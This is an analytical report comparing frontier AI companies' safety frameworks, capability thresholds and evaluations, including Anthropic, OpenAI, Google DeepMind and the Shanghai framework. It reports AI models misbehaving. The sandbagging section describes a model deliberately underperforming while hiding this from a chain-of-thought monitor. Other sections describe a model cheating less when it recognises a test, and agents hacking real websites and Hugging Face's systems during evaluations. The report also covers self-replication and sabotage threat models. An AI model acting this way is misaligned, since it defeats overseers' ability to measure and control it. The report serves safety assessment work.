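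Anthropic says that it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, alone and at reasonable cost, but that this might be impossible at higher levels. It cites a RAND report that describes the strongest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Under the old rule, inconclusive tests could therefore have obliged Anthropic to stop until it had protections that no company could build by itself. In the same revision, Anthropic also removed its promise to pause.

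Defenders of the rule point to what it achieved despite these problems. Anthropic says the need to comply led it to develop better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous content. It also says other companies adopted similar frameworks and, in some cases, similar classifiers. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks, and say the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The claim about Anthropic's own safeguards is the best supported, because the company built them to meet a standard it had already published. The rule's influence on rivals is harder to separate from METR's, since METR was already advising several organisations in September 2023.

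Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, had expected some of the trouble. In the 2024 paper, he described work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many of the tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He also wrote that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and that regulators might be able to start turning proven commitments into law after about two years. Some laws now require developers to publish a framework, but in February 2026 Anthropic still described government action on AI safety as slow.

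## Where each framework sets its capability thresholds

The four frameworks are closest on biological and chemical weapons, where each sets a threshold for models that would help an attacker make such weapons. They differ a good deal on other risks. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack, and OpenAI has none for persuasion or loss of control. The table compares the Shanghai framework with version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's, published as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

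| Risk | Shanghai framework | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow and red lines | Two thresholds, for non-novel and novel weapons | High and Critical | One CCL and a lower TCL, which also cover nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattack | Yellow and red lines | None | High and Critical | One CCL |
| Automated AI research | A line for models that pursue a hidden aim, with no measure of speed | One threshold, with two ways to meet it | High and Critical | Two CCLs |
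| Loss of control | Yellow and red lines | One threshold, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | None, but several abilities under study | One TCL |
| Persuasion | Yellow and red lines | None | None since April 2025 | One exploratory CCL |

### How the companies define a threshold

OpenAI ties its thresholds to "severe harm", meaning an event that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger of this kind, and Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of a new one. OpenAI removed its low and medium levels in April 2025 because they had played no part in its day-to-day work.

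Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could foreseeably cause severe harm, and sets each CCL at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. A TCL marks a lower level, where the harm could be significant but not severe. Google doesn't quantify "significant" or "severe".

Anthropic sets out its thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry. The table has four rows: non-novel chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development (R&D) in key domains. The thresholds column is titled "Capability or usage threshold", but usage matters mainly in the row on misaligned systems, where the threshold depends on both what a model can do and how much people rely on it.

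### The Shanghai method

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI consider the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability (E-T-C) together. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent definitions of these three terms. It is a companion to version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, which came out in July 2026, and covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and their colleagues work at Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

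The deployment environment is the setting in which a model runs. It includes the field of use, the users, the regulations that apply, the systems that depend on the model and the means of overseeing it. A change in the environment can make a model much more dangerous even if its abilities stay the same.

The threat source is whatever could set off the harm, such as a malicious user, a misaligned model, a human error or a failure in a system connected to the model. The Shanghai framework sorts its risks by source into misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, AI45Lab's website for the project, attributes misuse risks to malicious outsiders.

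The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do, without additional safeguards, for the harm to happen. Analysts focus most on bottleneck capabilities, which most directly determine whether an attacker or a misaligned model could succeed.

If a model could find the mistakes in a failed biology experiment, Yang and colleagues would call for a warning as this capability approached a dangerous level. An E-T-C analysis also covers where the model runs and who might misuse it. In a company laboratory with vetted staff and logged use, the main threat might be a rogue employee. On a public website, it might be anyone who can bypass the filters. If the weights are public, an attacker can remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved.

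This analysis produces the red and yellow lines. According to Chen and colleagues, a red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to it. In the biology example, the red line might be a mass-casualty attack that the model made possible. The yellow line might be a novice getting reliable help from the model with the hardest laboratory steps.

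The developer then places the model in one of three zones. Tse and colleagues adapt the zones to open-weight models, because a developer can't control deployment after publishing the weights.

| Zone | Model under the developer's control | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release, if the risk is broadly acceptable even from maliciously modified copies |
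| Yellow | Stronger mitigations and controlled deployment | Restricted or staged release, for example to vetted researchers |
| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both | Suspension of release while the developer re-evaluates the model |

The zones depend on the risk that remains after mitigation, so a model's zone can change while its capability stays the same. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers keep reducing the risk until it is acceptable.

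Tse and colleagues add a fourth dimension, societal resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. A model crosses a threshold when the environment, threat source and capability together create more risk than the society can absorb. For instance, a model with some knowledge of pathogens would be less dangerous if every company that sells synthetic DNA had to screen its orders. The same model could therefore cross a threshold in one country but not in another.

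They argue that the capability threshold should be lower for open-weight models. They also want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do with further training, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. They do not extend the argument to loss of control, because they find no substantial evidence that publishing the weights increases that risk.

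Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement across the four dimensions instead of a separate test for each, so two careful analysts could place the same model in different zones.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The threshold in Anthropic's first row covers significant help to people with basic technical training, but only for weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". OpenAI's High threshold is similar and covers meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind's CCL covers help that would add to the expected harm "at severe scale" when given to people with low to medium resources. Its TCL has almost the same wording but covers attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

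Google DeepMind bases both levels on "reference scenarios" but doesn't describe those scenarios in the framework. Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions therefore give outsiders a clearer picture of the attacker.

OpenAI compares a model's help with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. These fixed baselines keep the thresholds from drifting upwards. If OpenAI compared each model with the best one on the market, many small improvements could together make weapons much easier to build without any single model reaching the threshold.

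Anthropic's second row, on novel weapons, is unusually detailed. To meet the threshold, a model must be able to replace an expert whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit from a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred. Such a team might have millions of dollars and the support of people who recently earned PhDs from leading programmes. The model must cover the whole process, from designing the agent to releasing it, and the weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

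A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new pathogen in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control. It also reaches Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could engineer or synthesise a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Anthropic has no direct equivalent of this second condition, because both of its weapons thresholds concern the help a model gives people.

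The companies also treat nuclear and radiological weapons differently. Google DeepMind includes them in the same CCL as biological and chemical weapons, while Anthropic's current rows omit them. OpenAI moved them to a list of subjects for further research in April 2025. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that fissile material is hard to obtain, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

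The Shanghai framework has separate red lines for biological and chemical risks. In their 2025 risk report, Chen and colleagues assessed whether models could correct laboratory procedures, how much hazardous knowledge they had, and whether they refused dangerous requests. Refusal affects how dangerous a model is in ordinary use, but it is less useful for judging what someone could extract after removing the safeguards, which is what matters for open-weight models.

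### Cyberattack

Anthropic is unusual in having no cyberattack threshold. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that nearly all published frontier safety policies set triggers for offensive cyber capabilities.

Anthropic's policy has no capability level at which the company must treat hacking as a catastrophic risk. Its row on misaligned systems could cover a model that used hacking skills to sabotage its own developer's work, but none of its four rows would cover a criminal using a model to shut down a power grid. Anthropic can still restrict such a model, and its Risk Reports may cover threats outside those rows.

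OpenAI has the most detailed definitions. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI also worries that a model that could get past the company's sandboxes or monitoring might undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk.

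Critical requires much more, and a model can qualify in either of two ways. With suitable tools, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (those unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

Google DeepMind has one CCL for cyberattack, covering a model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. It has no cyberattack TCL, and so no formal level for a model whose hacking could do significant but not severe harm. The Shanghai framework has yellow and red lines for cyber offence. Chen and colleagues assessed models on two kinds of task: finding hidden data on a server and turning a security flaw into a working attack.

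### Automated AI research

Anthropic's fourth row covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. It applies to any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development or AI. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because that work suits current models and is easier to measure.

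A model meets the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. A model also meets the threshold if AI progress reaches double its normal rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

Because AI progress compounds, "double" the rate means squaring the yearly gain, not doubling it. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training triples in a year, and better algorithms make each unit of computing power three times as effective, which gives a 3 × 3 = 9-fold "effective scaleup". At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, giving a 9 × 9 = 81-fold scaleup. An 18-fold scaleup would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate, because ln 18 / ln 9 ≈ 1.32.

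In this example, if computing power still only tripled because chips and data centres take time to build, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold (81 / 3). That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic must also rule out cases where the speed-up came mainly from hiring more people or buying more computers, and the trend must make still greater acceleration likely.

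These baselines rule out the case that Anthropic excluded in July 2026, in which AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed to 3-fold a year without AI tools, but AI kept it at 9-fold. AI would have doubled the rate, because two years of 3-fold progress would fit into one (3 × 3 = 9), but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that the trend would probably continue unchanged if other factors kept cancelling out the help from AI, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement.

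That is a reasonable definition of acceleration, but a company in this position would already depend heavily on AI for its research. Anthropic would have to deal with the risk of sabotage under its row on misaligned systems instead.

Earlier versions of the policy also had a lower threshold. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025, one for automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The current table has no entry-level threshold. The April 2026 revision changed how the company would determine that a threshold had been crossed. Anthropic described this as mostly a clarification, but with "some substantive changes" to reflect what it had meant. Anthropic now says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

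OpenAI has kept a lower level, called High, which a model reaches if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The higher level, Critical, means fully automated AI research. The early sign would be an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The later sign would be that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024, for example four weeks, and that this pace lasts for several months.

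OpenAI's fivefold speedup is much faster than Anthropic's doubling. If normal progress were 9-fold a year at both companies, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold progress a year, while five times the rate would mean 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. OpenAI does not express its threshold this way. Its speed test alone would give a very late warning, but its agent test could be met much sooner.

Google DeepMind has two CCLs for AI development. A model reaches the acceleration level when developers have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google doesn't say how much faster, and by its wording the acceleration must already have happened. The automation level requires a model to be able to do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. This is a lower bar than replacing Anthropic's whole research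 staff if "any team" means a single team, but not if the model must be able to replace whichever team is chosen.

In the Shanghai researchers' risk report, "uncontrolled" AI research means that a model appears to follow its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. The red lines that Yang and colleagues adopted also concern AI that improves itself without human approval. Neither depends on how fast the research goes, so a model that made research ten times faster with its developers' full consent could reach the companies' thresholds without showing the behaviour that Chen and colleagues look for.

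### Loss of control

Anthropic's third row covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and give extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. Such a system reaches the threshold if, as a result, it could plausibly carry out sabotage that would irreversibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely.

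Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside large AI companies. A model working there might interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. Later, the threshold might also apply to systems that governments use. It doesn't require evidence that the model has harmful goals.

Google DeepMind has a TCL for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is a model's ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is its ability to find out about its own setting and use what it learns. A model reaches the TCL when it is capable enough at both that the company can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google DeepMind has no separate CCL for misalignment and relies on its two CCLs for AI research to identify models whose misalignment could do severe harm.

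OpenAI sets no threshold specifically for loss of control. Under its Research Categories, it studies related abilities, including whether a model can act for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperform in tests, undermine safeguards, and survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown. OpenAI says the threat models for long-range autonomy and self-replication are not yet mature enough for it to track these abilities fully. It considers misalignment when a model reaches High or Critical for another reason, but a model that was good only at deceiving its developers would not reach either level.

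The Shanghai framework has red lines for loss of control, which the laboratory's risk report breaks into more specific behaviours. One is self-replication, which Chen and colleagues describe as an AI agent installing a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. Self-replication is easier to observe than a general ability to undermine human control, although a model could be dangerous without ever copying itself.

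### Persuasion

Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind has a threshold for persuasion. Its critical capability level (CCL) covers a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially as research develops.

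OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not think the risks fitted its definition of severe harm and believed many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Anthropic's table has no row for persuasion. The Shanghai framework has red lines for large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation. Chen and colleagues count a significant shift in opinion as successful persuasion.

Changing someone's opinion is much easier than causing the severe harm in Google DeepMind's definition. A model that changes someone's mind in a conversation may do no damage, so a yellow result for persuasion is not evidence that the model is close to a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

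### Capability alone, or capability in a setting

If a developer gives an existing model access to the system that trains its successors, the model's capabilities don't change. It crosses none of OpenAI's thresholds, which are based on what a model can do or help someone do. But it may cross Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, because it now has access to something sensitive. An E-T-C analysis could also move the model into a higher zone, because its environment has changed.

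Google DeepMind's thresholds are harder to classify. The company describes them as capability levels, but several depend on "additional expected harm", which also depends on conditions outside the model. If hospitals and power companies improved their defences, the expected harm from the same hacking ability would fall.

Setting thresholds partly by deployment setting gives a more accurate picture of danger, especially for open-weight models. It also gives a developer more ways to argue that a powerful model is below the threshold, for example by promising close monitoring. With a threshold based on capability alone, the developer must first acknowledge that the model is dangerous and then show that its safeguards are good enough, and outsiders can examine those claims separately.

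OpenAI does consider the setting at that later stage. It also reassesses an existing model if a major change, such as publishing the weights, makes earlier reports outdated.

### How early the first warning comes

The first warning in the Shanghai framework comes at the yellow line, when a threat scenario becomes realistic but the unacceptable outcome has not occurred. Yang and colleagues wrote that setting such lines well would require scientific consensus on the risks and the boundaries.

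Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" slightly before each CCL to catch models that might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. If a model triggers an alert but turns out to be far from the CCL, the company may move the alert threshold. A TCL instead marks a smaller harm that needs attention in its own right.

OpenAI's framework has no formal level below High, which serves as the early warning for Critical. The company says it will start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before formally deciding that it has, so the timing depends on the company's forecasts.

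Anthropic's current policy has no general early-warning level. Its threshold for misaligned systems comes fairly early because it requires only that sabotage be plausible. The first formal threshold for AI research comes late, when models could replace the whole research staff or when the pace of progress has doubled or is about to double.

### Qualitative thresholds and changing definitions

Critics object that many of these thresholds are too vague to hold a company to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and it urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. The institute's earlier *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared company policies with the European Union's code of practice, which calls for "clear and measurable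 thresholds" for each systemic risk.

The companies say the science doesn't yet allow much more precision. Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. OpenAI combines test results with an overall judgement of the evidence.

Numerical thresholds would only partly limit a company's discretion. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, but the company still has to decide how to measure overall progress and estimate how fast it would have been without AI. A fixed baseline limits discretion more, because OpenAI can't later change how good the tools of 2021 were.

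The other complaint is that companies rewrite the thresholds as their models approach them. The changes since 2024 have gone in both directions.

| Date | Change | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic turns its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint for further testing | The abilities it first had in mind would not require ASL-3 | Looser |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a weapons threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Stricter |
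| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion and stops tracking nuclear risks | Persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm, and nuclear work is largely classified | Narrower |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds TCLs | To cover significant risks below the CCLs | Stricter |
| May 2026 | Anthropic revises its novel weapons threshold | To match the threat more closely | Unclear from the stated reason |
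| July 2026 | Anthropic excludes cases where AI only keeps progress at its usual pace | To catch the start of dramatic self-improvement | Narrower |

The most worrying change is the loss of Anthropic's entry-level threshold for AI research, because AI companies now use models for a growing share of that work. A lower threshold would have required a formal decision while people still did most of the research. In its changelog, Anthropic explains the May 2026 revision in a single phrase and doesn't say whether the new definition is easier or harder to meet.

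In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. Its model Astra reached that threshold before OpenAI had finished the update.

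## How models are tested against the thresholds

Testers can't measure most of these thresholds directly, so they choose tasks that need some of the same skills, decide what score would be worrying, and then judge what the result means for the threshold.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's first results

Shanghai AI Laboratory has run the same tests on Chinese and American models. For their July 2025 risk report, Chen and colleagues tested 18 models available by 10 July. Eight were Chinese (six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek), nine were American (four from Meta, two each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and one from Google), and one was from the French company Mistral AI.

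| Risk area | Main tests | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Finding hidden data on a server; turning a security flaw into a working attack | All green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge and refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most yellow |
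| Strategic deception and scheming | Making statements the model "believes" to be false when under pressure; deliberately underperforming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow the developer's aim while pursuing another | All green |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy of itself on other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
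| Collusion | Several AI agents working together to commit fraud | No zone given |

Chen and colleagues did not assign collusion a zone because they could not assess it from a model's capability alone. The yellow-zone results for deception and self-replication all came from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This is some evidence that these two risks grow as models get better at reasoning.

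All 18 models came from other developers, so the laboratory, which trains the InternLM models, had no product of its own to protect. This removes the most obvious bias in safety testing, though the laboratory could still gain from making its rivals look dangerous. An outside laboratory also usually has to wait for a model's release before testing it, so any warning comes late.

### Newer models in February 2026

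Liu, Yu and colleagues, also at the laboratory, updated the report in February 2026 with 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five American, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. They retested five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and the biological and chemical risks, so the doubt about biology and chemistry in the first report remained.

For cyber offence, they added 17 more complex scenarios, bringing the total to 32 simulated environments. They report that models solved easy and medium hacking puzzles quickly but consistently failed those that needed long-term planning. The models tended to succeed at the first attempt or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes.

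The results for persuasion were more worrying, because recent reasoning models were much better at changing opinions than the previous generation. The researchers also trained models to resist manipulation, which reduced the shift in the models' opinions by up to 62% without weakening their general abilities.

In the deception tests, training a model on data that was only 1–5% flawed made it dishonest, even on unrelated subjects. For AI research, the team studied agents that collect memories and build their own tools as they work. Some picked up unsafe shortcuts, and safety reminders gave only superficial protection. Agents that used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not clearly become less safe.

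Several of these findings explain how a risk arises, which is useful to developers but doesn't establish which zone a particular model is in. For example, knowing that a little flawed data can spread dishonesty isn't enough to determine whether GPT-5.2 has crossed a yellow line.

The finding about long-term planning became outdated within seven months, when OpenAI reported that its model Astra could work for many hours on a hacking task without help.

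### The evidence for rating Astra Critical

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, before it had finished testing Astra. The document explains that the company had concluded the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts, that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold.

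Some of the evidence came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra may have come across the flaws during training, which weakens this result. In one task, it failed to use the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one.

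OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found two previously unreported flaws, so it could not have memorized them.

The strongest evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra succeeded against the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to try again on that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours.

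These tests closely match the words "without human intervention" in OpenAI's definition, but they are weaker evidence of success against "many" well-defended systems, which the definition also requires. The security company Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI on more targets. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

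The results may have differed partly because OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. The evidence was open to interpretation, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating and its extra requirements could have pointed to Irregular's results.

OpenAI has also retired two older hacking tests because models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. One was a capture-the-flag test, the type Shanghai AI Laboratory uses to measure cyber-offence capability.

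Testing models for hacking ability can cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test called ExploitGym, and OpenAI has since used a version that stays offline. According to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its past tests after the events at OpenAI.

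### Biological tests and the problem of refusals

In biology, OpenAI rated Astra High but not Critical. It used four tests for the High threshold, all of practical laboratory knowledge that novices lack.

| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's mark for High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Fixing errors in published procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
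| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI based the marks on how well human experts did. It counts a refusal as a correct answer because a model that refuses may still be able to answer correctly. On the third test, this moved Astra's score from well below the mark to well above it. After three of the four scores exceeded their marks, OpenAI took the precaution of treating the model as High. But it is considering retiring two of those three tests because they may be too easy for current models.

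The same correction shows a disadvantage of testing another company's model. OpenAI could also use a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which rarely refuses. Outside laboratories normally test closed models with refusals in place, so a low score may reflect good safety training, limited knowledge or both. Open-weight models are easier to test because anyone can retrain them to stop refusing. Developers can get better evidence about their own models, but they also have more to lose from the result.

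For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four tests of whether Astra could predict the behaviour of proteins and viruses, and Astra scored below the mark on all of them. It scored 0.53 on one test, against a mark of 0.60, and its best score on another was 0.45, against a mark of 0.75. OpenAI says that the marks for the three new tests, based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, were difficult to set and that it expects to change them. The finding that Astra is not Critical in biology is therefore less secure than the scores suggest.

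### Deliberate underperformance

OpenAI also found that Astra was below High for AI self-improvement. In one of the five tests, the model had to find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the company's mark for High.

A low score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model was trying. To test whether Astra could hide its abilities, OpenAI told it to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate wrong answers.

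Astra did this on instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that it hides its abilities without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had much more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it wrote in its chain of thought, following instructions about its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol.

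OpenAI's finding that Astra is below High for self-improvement depends on whether the model was honest, but the Critical rating for cybersecurity does not, because Astra could not have faked a working attack on a browser.

### Automated AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic's latest Risk Report, from August 2026, covers events up to 15 July and concludes that none of the company's models had reached its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic qualified this conclusion, saying "we are less confident in this assessment", according to SiliconANGLE. A model can meet the threshold by replacing the research staff or by doubling the pace of progress, and the report gives evidence on both.

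For the first, Anthropic uses a test called CoBench, in which a model must find the underlying cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. The test excludes problems that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could solve reliably. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The highest score, 62.8%, came from an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company has no plans to release it.

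Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2 is clearly below that, but it is hard to say how long closing the gap would take. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi takes to be about a month of progress. Its lead on CoBench looks much larger. OpenAI's bug-finding test is similar in design, but the two companies use different problems, so Astra's 78% doesn't mean it is closer than Model 2 to replacing researchers.

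The evidence on pace is less exact. According to a news report on Webull, Claude writes a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products and systems, and AI has made the company's research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. Anthropic's most concrete tests have also begun to saturate, which is one reason the company is less confident.

Anthropic regards a doubling of the rate of progress as an early warning. It is worried about much faster progress, with an effective scaleup of between 1,000-fold and 10-billion-fold in a year. If normal progress is 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example, that would be roughly 3 to 10 times the normal rate (ln 1,000 / ln 9 ≈ 3.1, and ln 10¹⁰ / ln 9 ≈ 10.5). A company that correctly recognised a doubling would still have some room to act, though not necessarily much time.

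Anthropic chose the CoBench problems, set the 85% mark and scored its own models. An outside assessment, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR objected to the evidence, which does not mean that it thought the risk was high.

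thezvi suspects that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would follow its thresholds literally. If a model technically crossed one but seemed harmless, thezvi expects that the company would change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. If a model was obviously dangerous but technically below the line, the company would probably act as if it had crossed. The second habit makes the first less alarming, but in both cases the company's judgement counts for more than the test.

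### Models that recognise a test

The August report also rates the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Axios reports that Anthropic raised this rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Tests for this risk are especially hard to interpret because a model that detects it is being watched may behave better than usual.

In one Anthropic experiment, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any available means, including cheating. They then gave it coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. When they presented the tasks as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less and often reasoned that passing the test meant not cheating. Before this training, the model had behaved much the same with or without that framing. Good behaviour on an obvious test may therefore be weak evidence of how such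 a model would behave in real use.

Anthropic argues that this kind of awareness only partly undermines its assessments. thezvi thinks it could undermine them much more, particularly if the model is dangerous, because a dangerous model would have the most reason to behave well during a test. OpenAI similarly warns in Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

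Anthropic also relies on monitoring everyday internal use, where there are fewer signs of a test for a model to detect. This is sensible, but the company can miss problems for a long time even when it has the records, as it did with the 141,006 cases of unintended internet access.

### Google DeepMind's two research thresholds

Google DeepMind reports the same overall result for AI research. According to FutureSearch's AI forecasts, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both the acceleration and automation CCLs as "not reached". FutureSearch puts the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at about 30%.

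In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google explained that it has separate levels for acceleration and automation because either could increase some of the risks by itself, though the two would probably appear together. Google also described the threat models as "abstract, uncertain, and novel", which makes it hard to know what to test for.

Google DeepMind starts with early-warning tests, then analyses the model's capabilities more broadly and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). A verdict of "not reached" is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how close the model came. Anthropic's 62.8% against a mark of 85% is more informative, even if the mark is debatable.

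### Whether doubt counts as crossing

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The same day, it said that it was tightening security and pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It decided that the model had crossed the threshold more than three weeks later. OpenAI was similarly cautious in biology, where it counted refusals as correct answers and treated Astra as High before further laboratory studies could settle the matter.

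In 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them. It has since moved away from this approach. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy puts less emphasis on establishing whether a model has reached particular thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. In August 2026, Anthropic became less confident that its models were below the threshold for AI research, but still judged that they had not reached it.

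The older rule would have made that verdict harder to defend, because Anthropic would have had to show that Model 2 was far enough below the threshold. A score of 62.8% on a test the company designed might not have been enough.

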